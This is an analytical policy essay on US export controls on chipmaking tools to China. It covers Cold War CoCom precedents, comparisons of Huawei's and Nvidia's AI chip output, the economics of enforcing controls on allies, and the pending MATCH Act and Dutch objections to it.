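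China had made almost no progress in lithography by 2024 and far more in etching and deposition, but this difference doesn't show whether controls were the main cause of progress. If they were, one might expect the most progress in lithography, where China lost access to EUV in 2019. But lithography is also the hardest technology to copy, and etching and deposition are where American suppliers are strongest and Chinese buyers had most reason to fear being cut off.

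The growth of the domestic share since 2022 somewhat supports Reinsch's view. Even if 35% is too high, Chinese toolmakers seem to have gained ground much faster after the broad controls than in the decade before. The new purchasing requirement and the boom in chip demand must explain part of the increase, though the requirement may itself be a response to the controls. The controls probably sped up the development of Chinese etching and deposition tools. The case that they did the same for lithography is weaker, because the government was already spending heavily on it and the Chinese machines still need Japanese components that tighter controls could cut off.

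A control can still be worth imposing if it speeds up China's own toolmakers. Suppose China would take twelve years to develop a good immersion machine if it could keep buying ASML's, and a ban cut this to eight. China would spend those eight years without new machines it could otherwise have bought. After that, ASML would face a competitor four years early, and the sender would have less to threaten China with. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a lead in AI chips is worth during those eight years. If the ban instead cut the wait from three years to two, the sender would gain only two years in return for the lost sales.

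## How far has outside supply weakened technology denial, in the Cold War and now?

From 1949 to 1994, the United States tried to deny technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which also included Japan and most of the United States' NATO allies. Members agreed on lists of technology to withhold, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that CoCom's history is a reason for pessimism about the chip controls on China.

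CoCom was an informal agreement, not a treaty. Its members could ask to sell a listed item if they thought it no longer mattered much to the military, and in the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were better, there were thousands of exceptions a year. The United States used them too. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

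### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. Toshiba Machine built the machines and Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to shape submarine propellers more precisely, which made the submarines quieter and harder for NATO to track. By Lind and Mastanduno's account, American intelligence analysts noticed in 1987 that Soviet propellers were far more advanced than any the country had made before, and a US investigation then uncovered the sale.

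Toshiba at first refused to sell to Soviet buyers, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar machines, also against CoCom's rules. A company in that position expects to lose the order to a competitor if it refuses, and doubts that refusing will protect anyone. Applied Materials' manager had the same worry about SMIC. The French sales also mean that Toshiba and Kongsberg may not be solely to blame for the quieter propellers.

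Soviet submarines threatened both Japan and Norway, so the case fits Early's emphasis on profit better than the realist view. But it is better evidence about firms than about governments, because the sale broke rules that both governments had accepted.

Congress punished the companies through the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988. For three years, the act banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and barred US government agencies from buying from their parent companies, with some exceptions.

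After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European firms that were working on a Soviet pipeline, although they had broken no such rule. European governments told the firms to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts, and the embargo hardly affected the Soviet Union. A government can defend a company much more easily against a rule it never agreed to.

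### How much did CoCom delay the Soviet Union?

Maurice Mountain, who had directed the US Defense Department's work on export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. His estimate is for the whole lead, part of which would have existed without controls, though it is sometimes read as the delay that CoCom caused.

The Defense Department later produced another estimate, using documents from a source inside the KGB unit that collected Western technology. It put the American lead in microelectronics at 10–12 years in the mid-1970s and 4–6 years in the mid-1980s, and attributed the fall to Soviet acquisitions. The two estimates overlap in time, but their leads differ by a factor of two or more. They may use different definitions of the field, or one may compare laboratories and the other factories. Mountain also had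 a reason to show that the controls worked, while officials in the 1980s had a reason to show that they were failing, because they wanted to tighten them.

The economist Philip Hanson concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, because it helped delay their development. His caution seems right, since nobody can observe how fast the Soviet Union would have advanced with free access to Western technology.

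The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had acquired about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Around a thousand KGB agents were collecting technology worldwide, including about a hundred at the Soviet embassy in Tokyo. American companies and others based in West Germany helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory. Much of the leakage through CoCom's controls was therefore espionage and illegal diversion, which can happen even when every allied government supports the controls.

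### Was access the Soviet Union's main problem?

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it couldn't make good use of the technology it obtained. Soviet factory managers had to meet output quotas. Stopping production to install a new process put the quota at risk, and managers who kept the old process had no competitors to lose business to. New processes also need new suppliers, but Soviet industries had few direct links with one another, and little technology passed between military and civilian producers. Copying Western chip designs added further delay, because the West had moved on by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a design and equipped a factory to make it.

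This explains a lot about the civilian economy, but it is harder to reconcile with the Defense Department's later estimate, which Lind and Mastanduno also cite. If the American lead in microelectronics shrank by about six years in a decade, the Soviets must have made about sixteen years' worth of American progress in ten. A country that could not absorb foreign technology is unlikely to have done that. Either the estimate overstates how far the Soviets caught up, or their military could absorb technology that the rest of the economy could not. Lind and Mastanduno do describe the Soviet military as reasonably capable of innovation.

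Denial can also cause poor absorption. A factory that gets a machine through a front company has to run it without the training, spare parts and repairs that the maker provides to legal buyers. Some of what looks like Soviet incompetence therefore probably resulted from having to smuggle.

### Does the argument carry over to China?

China is much better at using foreign technology than the Soviet Union was. Its companies now supply about 80% of the world's exported solar cells and 80% of its lithium-ion batteries, and SMIC learned to make 7 nm chips with immersion lithography machines. Lind and Mastanduno call the present situation "the worst of both worlds" because China obtains restricted technology and absorbs it.

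But if China absorbs technology well, withholding it should do more damage. Suppose, as a simplified and invented example, that a country's progress equals the share of foreign technology it obtains multiplied by the share of that technology it can use. Two countries each obtain 60%, but the first can use 30% of it and the second 80%, so their progress is 18% and 48% of what is possible. If new controls halve what each can obtain, the first loses 9 percentage points and the second loses 24. CoCom may have achieved little because the Soviet economy would have lagged anyway, but that explanation doesn't apply to controls on a country whose main problem is access.

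The answer then depends on whether China actually gets the technology. Most of Lind and Mastanduno's evidence that it does concerns finished chips. Smugglers can hide Nvidia chips in a shoebox, and Chinese military institutes have bought restricted chips on the open market. Shipping an EUV machine takes three Boeing 747s, according to McGuire, and ASML has never sent one to China. Chinese factories did obtain many immersion machines, but mostly because the Dutch government allowed it. Lind and Mastanduno also cite the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. But the gap between Chinese and American AI models is a poor measure of how well tool controls work, because developers can train models on imported, smuggled or rented chips and can partly make up for a shortage with better algorithms.

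Their comparison of the allies then and now is more persuasive. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Soviet Union also threatened nearly every CoCom member directly, while the Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China. If CoCom's members quarrelled over exports in those conditions, today's allies have more reason to do so.

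### Capability, volume and cost

Technology denial can aim to limit how advanced the target's products can be (capability), how many it can make (volume) or how cheaply it can make them (cost). Outside supply can defeat one of these aims and leave the others largely intact. The Toshiba sale defeated the capability aim, which was enough because a navy needs only a few dozen propellers and can accept a high cost for them. A few smuggled machines would help far less with training and running AI models, which takes hundreds of thousands of chips.

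In 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated how Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, compares with Nvidia. An "H100-equivalent" is the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: transistors per square millimetre, newest AI chips | 113 million | 224 million |
| Capability: low-precision calculations per second, leading chip | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
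| Volume: AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Volume: AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Volume: H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Cost: calculations per second for each dollar | 0.10 trillion | 0.34 trillion |

The Nvidia column covers both American and allied industry, since TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's most advanced chips and much of their memory comes from South Korea.

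### How advanced are China's chips?

American officials wanted to keep China from making any advanced logic chips, which their regulations define as 14/16 nm or better. By that standard, they have failed to deny China the capability. In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC.

Machines bought abroad made this possible. An immersion machine can't print the finest lines of a 7 nm chip in one pass, because neighbouring lines would blur together. In multipatterning, the factory splits the lines into two or more sets with wider gaps. It prints and processes one set, then prints the next in the gaps. Each extra pass takes time on an expensive machine, and a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin the chip. Yields fall sharply as a result, according to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think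 tank.

But if the aim is to keep as large a lead as possible, the controls look better. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that China was two generations behind the leading chipmakers in 2019 and had since fallen three behind. The count depends on how generations are defined. Lind and Mastanduno write that SMIC has made 5 nm chips, McGuire says it can make nothing better than 7 nm at scale, and Epoch puts its latest process in a "5–7 nm class". Transistor density is a more reliable measure than these names, and Epoch expects TSMC to keep an advantage of about two to one in density until 2030, because both companies will improve. The latest evidence from a finished product also suggests a continuing gap. A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip found that SMIC had packed in transistors more densely than before but that the chip was still much less efficient than its foreign rivals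 (Lee 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

Huawei's AI chips lag by more than density alone would suggest. Its Ascend 950DT can do about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100 of 2022, though it moves data in and out of memory about as fast. Epoch puts Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia and expects it to stay there until at least 2030. Huawei has since moved up the expected release of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. That would shorten the lag somewhat if the chip arrives on time and in quantity.

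In the longer term, Huawei plans to get round the limits of its lithography by stacking layers of circuits. It intends to use the technique in AI chips from 2030 and hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031. Most of the machines that align and bond the layers fall outside export controls, and the leading makers include Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria. China accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter, though Epoch treats the equipment makers' sales as a noisy market signal. Nvidia also plans to stack its circuits, two years before Huawei and on a 1.6 nm process, so the technique may help China advance without catching up.

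### How many AI chips can China make?

Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of its uncertainty range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimated 4%, although it deliberately assumed a higher output of two million Huawei chips.

These figures compare only two companies. Epoch assumes that Huawei produces about 80% of Chinese companies' AI computing power, which would put the Chinese total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia uses about 52% of the world's supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. If the other users got as much computing power from each unit of memory as Nvidia does, the world total would be about 44 million H100-equivalents, and China's share would be 2–3%. This rough estimate is close to IAPS's figure of 1–2% of American output.

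Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 varied widely, and the gap shows how much it relied on foreign parts. The House Select Committee on the CCP cited a US government assessment of no more than 200,000 chips, which covers those made in China, and another analyst's estimate of 800,000, which includes chips assembled from foreign components. Epoch also arrives at the higher figure. Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, in breach of American controls. Chinese firms had also stockpiled around 13 million stacks of fast memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. By the earlier definitions, neither was backfilling, because the TSMC wafers were illegal diversion and the stockpile was ordinary trade that took place before the controls.

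Foreign memory still matters in 2026. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million chips breaks down as follows:

- 750,000 with a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity
- 430,000 with memory from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese fast memory
- 80,000 with fast memory smuggled in 2026

About a third of the chips therefore use stockpiled or smuggled memory. These include the more powerful models, so they provide roughly two-fifths of the total computing power. Epoch warns that its smuggling figures are speculative, but the stockpile is better documented and should run out this year.

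Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and many of the 910C's logic circuits reportedly came from TSMC. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the data centre's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts this at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

### Are tools or memory holding production back?

Epoch considers memory the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026, and a rough calculation supports this. Each Ascend 950 contains two pieces of logic silicon of about 400 square millimetres, and a standard wafer has room for about 140 of them. In an example Epoch gives, 70% of small phone chips work. Larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect, so the same density of defects would leave about 35% of the Ascend pieces usable, or about 50 per wafer, enough for 25 chips. Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend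 950s would then need about 43,000 wafers over the year, fewer than 4,000 a month. Even if only 10% of the pieces worked, Huawei would need about 12,500 wafers a month.

SMIC should have far more capacity than that. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Perhaps the forecast was too high, or phone chips take up much of the capacity, or yields are worse than assumed in the calculation. Huawei, as SMIC's most important customer, may also get what it needs while smaller designers wait. China's share of world sales of advanced logic chips was in the low single digits in 2025, according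 to the Select Committee, so its capacity remains small by international standards even if the forecast is right.

CXMT, the Chinese company with the largest plans for fast memory, buys chipmaking tools from four of the five big toolmakers. Epoch uses a forecast in which CXMT's capacity for this memory grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Its success will probably depend partly on foreign tools. Export controls cover Lam's machines for etching the vertical channels through stacked chips but not Tokyo Electron's, so Tokyo Electron may be able to backfill.

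Even if CXMT meets its targets, Huawei's 2028 output using only Chinese fast memory would be about 1% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch projects that Huawei would produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### What did purchases after October 2022 add?

China bought 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, 70% of the total, so ASML must have sold about 130 worldwide. If it sold a similar number in 2023, when China's share was 45%, China bought nearly 60 that year. That makes about 150 machines in the two years after the American rules of October 2022, compared with 15–20 a year just before.

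These purchases probably increased production volume more than they improved capability. A chipmaker needs many months to install new machines and tune a process, so SMIC must have ordered much of the equipment used to make the Mate 60's chip before October 2022.

It takes few immersion machines to make a lot of 7 nm wafers. If a machine completes 100,000 passes a month and each wafer needs 50 passes (invented but plausible figures), one machine could handle 2,000 wafers a month, and 30 could handle the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis forecast. China bought about five times that many machines in two years. Most are presumably in factories that make older chips, as the buyers said they would be. But China seems to have enough immersion machines to make far more advanced chips if its factories can solve their problems with yields, memory and other tools. *China's foundries have won the mature-node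 argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) lists high-end measurement equipment and lithography among the remaining gaps.

ASML also services the machines it has sold to China. CNAS cites an expert who says they need the company's maintenance about every six months, and it argues that without it they would deteriorate significantly within a year. The decline might be slower, because independent engineers already service some of them. Still, ASML's servicing contributes to China's current output from machines sold years ago, including some sold before any restrictions existed.

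### What does it cost China?

At the prices Epoch assumes, a dollar spent on Nvidia's leading chip buys about 3.4 times as many calculations per second as a dollar spent on Huawei's. For tasks limited by memory speed, the two chips offer about the same value. Epoch's price of $20,000 for Huawei's chip, the Ascend 950DT, is a guess. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI processors in 2026, which is only $8,000 per chip if divided among 1.5 million chips. The 950DT's price is probably higher than that, because Huawei keeps some of its chips and the 950DT is one of its better models. But it may still be below $20,000, which would make the gap in value smaller than Epoch's figure. The gap in production costs could be larger, because Nvidia's prices include a very high profit margin.

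SMIC is still profitable despite its higher costs. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's revenue passed $3 billion for the first time and its net profit nearly tripled to $479 million. Its factories were running at 93.7% of capacity, and it was raising prices. The accounts don't show whether the 7 nm lines are profitable on their own, since SMIC sells far more older chips than 7 nm ones. But James describes Chinese AI companies as a captive market, created by American restrictions on the chips they would otherwise buy.

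Inside China, the extra cost falls on customers with few alternatives and on a government willing to subsidise them. The cost would matter more if Huawei tried to sell AI chips abroad, where buyers can choose Nvidia. China has few AI chips to spare for export because its output is so small and domestic demand so strong, though CNAS worries that it could eventually offer other countries cheaper ones.

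## What can a government do to stop third parties from supplying the target?

In the invented example, a firm in a third country sells to the target if

$200 million − *d* × $180 million > *p* × $2 billion,

where *d* is the share of the machines that other customers would buy and *p* is the chance of a penalty. With no other customers, the firm sells whenever *p* is below 10%. Each measure in the table changes a part of this calculation.

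| Measure | What it changes | Effect in the example, with no other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules agreed with the firm's government | *p*, because the firm's own government now enforces the ban | *p* rises from 2% to perhaps 50%, so the firm refuses |
| Compensation | Adds a payment for refusing the order | $100 million lowers the break-even chance to 5% |
| Foreign direct product rule | *p*, because the sender's law now covers the sale | *p* rises from 2% to perhaps 12%, so the firm refuses |
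| Heavier penalties | The $2 billion | $4 billion lowers the break-even chance to 5% |
| Limits on parts and servicing | The $200 million, because buyers pay less for a machine they can't maintain | A profit of $80 million lowers the break-even chance to 4% |

### Rules agreed with allies

A ban by the seller's own government is usually the most reliable measure. That government can inspect the company and withhold its licences, and the company can't turn to it for protection as it could against a foreign rule. If every capable supplier faces the same ban, a firm that refuses an order also won't lose it to a competitor, the fear that persuaded Toshiba to sell. The best evidence for chipmaking tools is the Dutch refusal to license EUV machines, which has kept them out of China entirely.

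Agreement takes time, though, and the sender has to settle for what its partners will accept. The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 came most of a year after the American ones and left out most controls on particular buyers. The next round may be harder because, according to Reiners (2026) in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, European governments don't share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI. He thinks the EU benefits when Chinese developers compete with the closed American laboratories. But the EU is preparing strong trade measures against China for reasons of its own, mainly industrial overcapacity and China's hold on supply chains. Reiners sees room for a deal in which EU countries deliver on their promises to depend less on China.

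### Compensation and other inducements

A sender could compensate an ally for the business it gives up. JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act would cost ASML 10% of its revenue, which is about €4.5 billion a year at the company's 2026 sales forecast. If 40% of that revenue would have been profit, as in the invented example, full compensation would cost about €1.8 billion a year.

The payment needed would be much smaller while other customers are short of machines. With *d* at 1, the firm in the example earns $180 million by selling elsewhere and $200 million by selling to the target, so $20 million would cover the difference. A sender that wants to buy cooperation should therefore do it during a boom. There is little evidence on whether such payments work. They also give companies a reason to exaggerate their losses and allies a reason to hold out for more, and they don't address a government's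 objection to taking orders.

A government can offer third countries an exemption from its own rules without spending public money. But the United States exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its widened foreign direct product rule while their companies could still sell to many listed Chinese factories, so it had less to offer the two countries in return for stopping those sales.

### The foreign direct product rule

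A country's export law usually applies to goods that leave its territory. The foreign direct product rule instead applies American law to foreign products based on how they were made. It can cover a machine made directly with American technology or software, or one made in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology. Since December 2024 it can also cover a machine that contains a chip made with American equipment. A Dutch company shipping a Dutch machine from the Netherlands may therefore need a licence from Washington.

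The rule has worked against at least one very capable supplier. In 2020 the United States applied it to chips made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Huawei later obtained TSMC wafers through another company, so the rule still needs investigators to enforce it. ASML's case is less clear. It briefly needed an American licence to send two of its immersion models to SMIC's most advanced lines, until the Dutch government took over the licensing of both in 2024. The Dutch may have acted partly to regain control of the decision. If so, the American rule worked by prompting an allied one.

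Applying the rule to allies gives their companies a reason to remove American parts from their products, as one Japanese toolmaker reportedly has. Removing those parts does not exempt a tool from the clause about chips, because American equipment is used to make nearly all chips. A toolmaker could hardly escape that clause in the short run, but over a decade or more it would reward anyone who built a chip factory without American equipment.

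### Penalties on firms

A large penalty deters only if the seller believes the sanctioning government will impose it. The strongest evidence that penalties can deter comes from the sanctions on Russia. Exporters in neutral countries held back on sales to Russia if they sold a lot to the sanctioning countries. Many foreign subsidiaries of American companies also obeyed the Cuban embargo, but the European firms building the Soviet pipeline kept working on it.

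ASML would lose a lot of business if the United States barred it from the American market, but American chipmakers would lose their only supplier of EUV machines. A moderate penalty that Washington would be willing to impose may therefore deter more than an enormous one. For example, a 20% chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $400 million, twice the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing $20 billion.

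Toshiba and Kongsberg made sales that their own countries' laws prohibited. If an ally's law allows the sale, penalizing the firm also means a dispute with the ally's government.

### Parts and servicing

A government imposing sanctions can block the sale of a foreign machine to the target without punishing anyone if its own companies make essential components. For example, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for lithography machines. If the US government licensed the export of those parts only for machines going to approved buyers, ASML would have to comply or find another light source.

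Unlike ordinary export controls, servicing limits also affect machines the target already owns. The seller loses more than the servicing fees, because every other customer learns that a foreign government can end the maintenance of a machine they have paid for.

### The enforcement problem

If a sender restrains only its own firms, foreign rivals take their market, but punishing an ally's firms damages the alliance. On the first problem, Bapat and Kwon argue that the senders with the most trade to withhold also find it hardest to restrain their own firms.

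One can reason in a similar way about an ally's firms. Let *V* be what complete denial is worth to the sender, *s* the share of the withheld supply that third parties replace if the sender acts alone, and *t* the share they replace if the sender extends its rules to them. If the quarrel with the ally costs *A*, extending the rules is worthwhile when

(*s* − *t*) × *V* > *A*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that complete denial is worth $10 billion to the sender and would lose its own firms $3 billion. If third parties replace 80% of the supply, acting alone achieves only $2 billion worth of denial, so the sender would do better not to start. Extending the rules to third parties cuts replacement to 10% and adds $7 billion of value. If the resulting quarrel with an ally would cost $4 billion, the sender will go ahead, and an ally that can see this may prefer to write its own rules first. If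 the quarrel would cost $8 billion, the sender will back down, and an ally that can see this will keep selling.

A legislature can change this by making it politically damaging for the government to back down. Suppose that ignoring a law would cause the government political trouble equivalent to a $5 billion loss. It would then extend the rules even if that caused an $8 billion quarrel, which gives the ally a reason to give in. If the ally gives in, the sender gains $9 billion from denial and loses $3 billion in sales, for a net gain of $6 billion. If the ally holds out, the sender also bears the $8 billion loss from the quarrel and ends up $2 billion worse off than with no policy. On these numbers, such a law is worthwhile only if the chance that the ally gives in is above 25%.

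This is roughly the gamble in the MATCH Act, under which a deadline set by Congress would replace a threat that the president can drop.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of Congress introduced two versions of a bill in April 2026: the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Later that month, the House bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered the committee considering it a softer replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

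Under all three, American officials first list the tools and factories to cover, then ask each allied country that makes such tools to adopt two kinds of control. One would ban exports of the listed tools to all of China, except to factories that foreign companies already own there. The other would ban exports of almost any chipmaking item to the listed factories. The United States has to apply its own controls to American products by the same deadline.

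Under the bills, if an ally hasn't adopted equivalent controls by the deadline, the Commerce Department must impose American ones on that country's exports. It can claim authority over the machines directly, restrict the American components inside them, or both. The bills cover foreign products with any American content, or any controlled American content in the House texts, whereas present rules usually set a threshold of 10% or 25%. They also cover products containing a chip presumably made with American technology. Once an ally adopts equivalent controls, Washington may lift its own for that country, but it must restore them if the ally later weakens its rules.

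| | Senate bill | House bill as introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Tools it lists | All immersion DUV machines, some etching and deposition tools, and others | Much the same | Identifies tools mostly by export-control category |
| Chinese factories | Those making advanced chips; all those of SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei and Hua Hong; toolmakers | Much the same | Those making advanced chips; those of SMIC, YMTC and CXMT already under American restrictions; toolmakers |
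| Servicing | Licence needed, policy of denial | Licence needed, policy of denial | Licence needed, no denial policy in the main clause |
| Expiry | None | Five years | Five years |

If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the original versions would give allies until 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the extension. The substitute would give them until 17 August, or 16 October with the extension. Chinese factories could use the time to stockpile machines. At the 2024 rate of 90 immersion machines a year, they would buy about 37 in the shortest period, 150 days, and 74 in the longest, 300 days, though ASML has little spare capacity to fill extra orders. All three versions require officials who use the extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

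### How far the coverage could extend

The Senate bill could cover much more than immersion lithography. It includes any tool unless China can make it in sufficient volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. "Sufficient" means enough to meet 75% of demand in China and the other countries of concern. "Comparable" means that a chipmaker elsewhere would be as willing to use the Chinese tool for mass production. Chinese toolmakers supplied just over 40% of China's purchases of etching and deposition tools in 2025, and a smaller share of most other types. Read literally, the test would bar most foreign chipmaking tools from China, including those for older chips.

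The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, as Quell reported. That could happen if officials applied the test strictly, but they would have some discretion in defining each type of tool.

If read strictly, the bill would also cost American companies a lot of money. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025. The bill would end their disadvantage against Dutch and Japanese rivals partly by closing much of the Chinese market to all of them.

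### Could the White House decline to act?

The versions differ in what happens if officials delay. Under the Senate bill, American controls on an ally take effect only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel could decline to certify this. It would miss a legal deadline, but the controls would not take effect automatically.

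The House texts reverse the default by requiring officials to extend the controls unless they certify that all the allied supplier countries have aligned. Some of those controls apply only to countries that officials have listed as holdouts, so an administration could still weaken them by leaving the list empty. The servicing clause doesn't depend on that list.

Another provision of the House substitute, meant to change the seller's calculation, requires Washington to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers and parts makers when it extends its controls, setting out their obligations and the penalties. A company that received such a letter could hardly claim later that it hadn't known. The substitute also guards against the first half of the enforcement problem, because it doesn't direct officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies fail to match.

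Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how aggressively it applies the law, and notes that President Trump has tried to keep good relations with Xi Jinping. In the invented example, that lowers the $5 billion cost of backing down. Allies then have less reason to give in, although a future president could still apply the law aggressively to ASML.

### Servicing in the three texts

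All the versions define servicing to include installation, repairs, calibration, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and maintenance advice. ASML could not avoid the rule by guiding Chinese engineers over video.

The two original bills would require officials to refuse servicing licences for the listed factories, and for the listed tools anywhere in China except at the exempt foreign-owned plants. The substitute requires a licence in the same places but applies its presumption of denial only to exports. But a later clause requires officials to certify every year that they review servicing applications for the listed factories "under the same standard" as exports. The Commerce Department could probably defend either applying the presumption to servicing at those factories or not applying it. The difference could decide whether a factory that makes car chips on ASML machines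 can still get regular maintenance for them.

The Senate version's servicing rule is narrower than the House versions'. It applies only to items under the jurisdiction of an ally that has failed to align, while the House versions cover all servicing at the listed factories once the duty takes effect.

### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The MATCH Act had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters were trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always enacts. According to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026), the House had passed its defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats were keeping the Senate's version from reaching the floor over the war with Iran and the growth in spending. The two chambers normally negotiate a compromise text, and then each votes on it.

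Reiners wrote on 18 November that the MATCH Act and two other bills looked set to go into the defence bill. He says the MATCH Act had seemed unlikely to pass until new revelations about the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China strengthened the supporters of tighter controls. A week later, 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), citing DIGITIMES, reported that Congress was still negotiating and that the wording could change. The Dutch government evidently thought it could still influence the outcome, since Sjoerdsma was going to Washington for what The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) called a last-minute effort. So it is uncertain whether the final defence bill will include the MATCH Act and, if it does, whether the servicing clause will follow the original bills or the substitute.

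### The sponsors' case

In a statement from his office, Senator Pete Ricketts argues that controls on named companies are a patchwork that Beijing easily evades with front companies, and that rules stricter than the allies' put American companies at a disadvantage. A country-wide control does address the problem of front companies, because it applies whoever the Chinese buyer claims to be. His Democratic co-sponsor, Andy Kim, puts more weight on diplomacy with allies.

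The Senate bill describes reaching an agreement with allies, including through "positive incentives", as the best and most sustainable path. It requires officials to brief Congress on possible incentives within 90 days but provides no money for them. An ally therefore knows what will happen if it refuses, but very little about what it would gain by agreeing.

The sponsors can also argue that diplomacy has been slow. Washington was already pressing the Dutch about servicing in spring 2024, and the gap was still open when the sponsors introduced the bill two years later. A deadline might produce a decision that repeated visits haven't. But the 2019 and 2023 agreements came from negotiation without a public ultimatum, which made it easier for Dutch ministers to present the result as their own policy.

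### The European objections

The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill for months. In June, ministers were in Washington about it for the second time in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November, the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Its stated grounds are sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also voiced serious concerns on 30 November, according to People's Daily Online.

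The Netherlands would keep its own licensing system if it adopted controls with the same practical effect, and supporters of the bill could cite this in answer to the objection about sovereignty. But the Dutch would then be free to decide only how to carry out an American policy. Washington's aim may be sensible, but that matters less to the objection, because a government that accepts one such deadline makes another more likely.

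The economic objection is weaker than it would have been two years ago, because other customers want ASML's machines. It is stronger for servicing, because the bill could stop ASML from fulfilling its contracts to maintain machines in China. ASML's main argument against the bill is that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking, which is more plausible for some tools than for others.

Reiners warns that if ASML stopped servicing Chinese machines, Beijing might retaliate against the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. The sponsors have not really answered this concern. When China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies suffered too. An ally weighing the MATCH Act therefore has to compare punishment by the United States with punishment by China. The sender could make compliance more attractive by promising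 to share the losses from Chinese retaliation, but none of the three texts does so.

Some Dutch politicians want protective measures at the European level. Europe could forbid its companies to obey the American rules, as Canada and Britain did over Cuba. ASML would then have to break one side's law. Because it depends on American components, it would probably break Europe's, or stop selling to China and give other reasons.

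### Would Chinese machines stop without servicing?

ASML sold roughly 150 immersion machines to buyers in China in 2023 and 2024. The total is very probably above 200 when earlier and later purchases are included. Some of these machines are in foreign-owned factories, which the bills mostly exempt.

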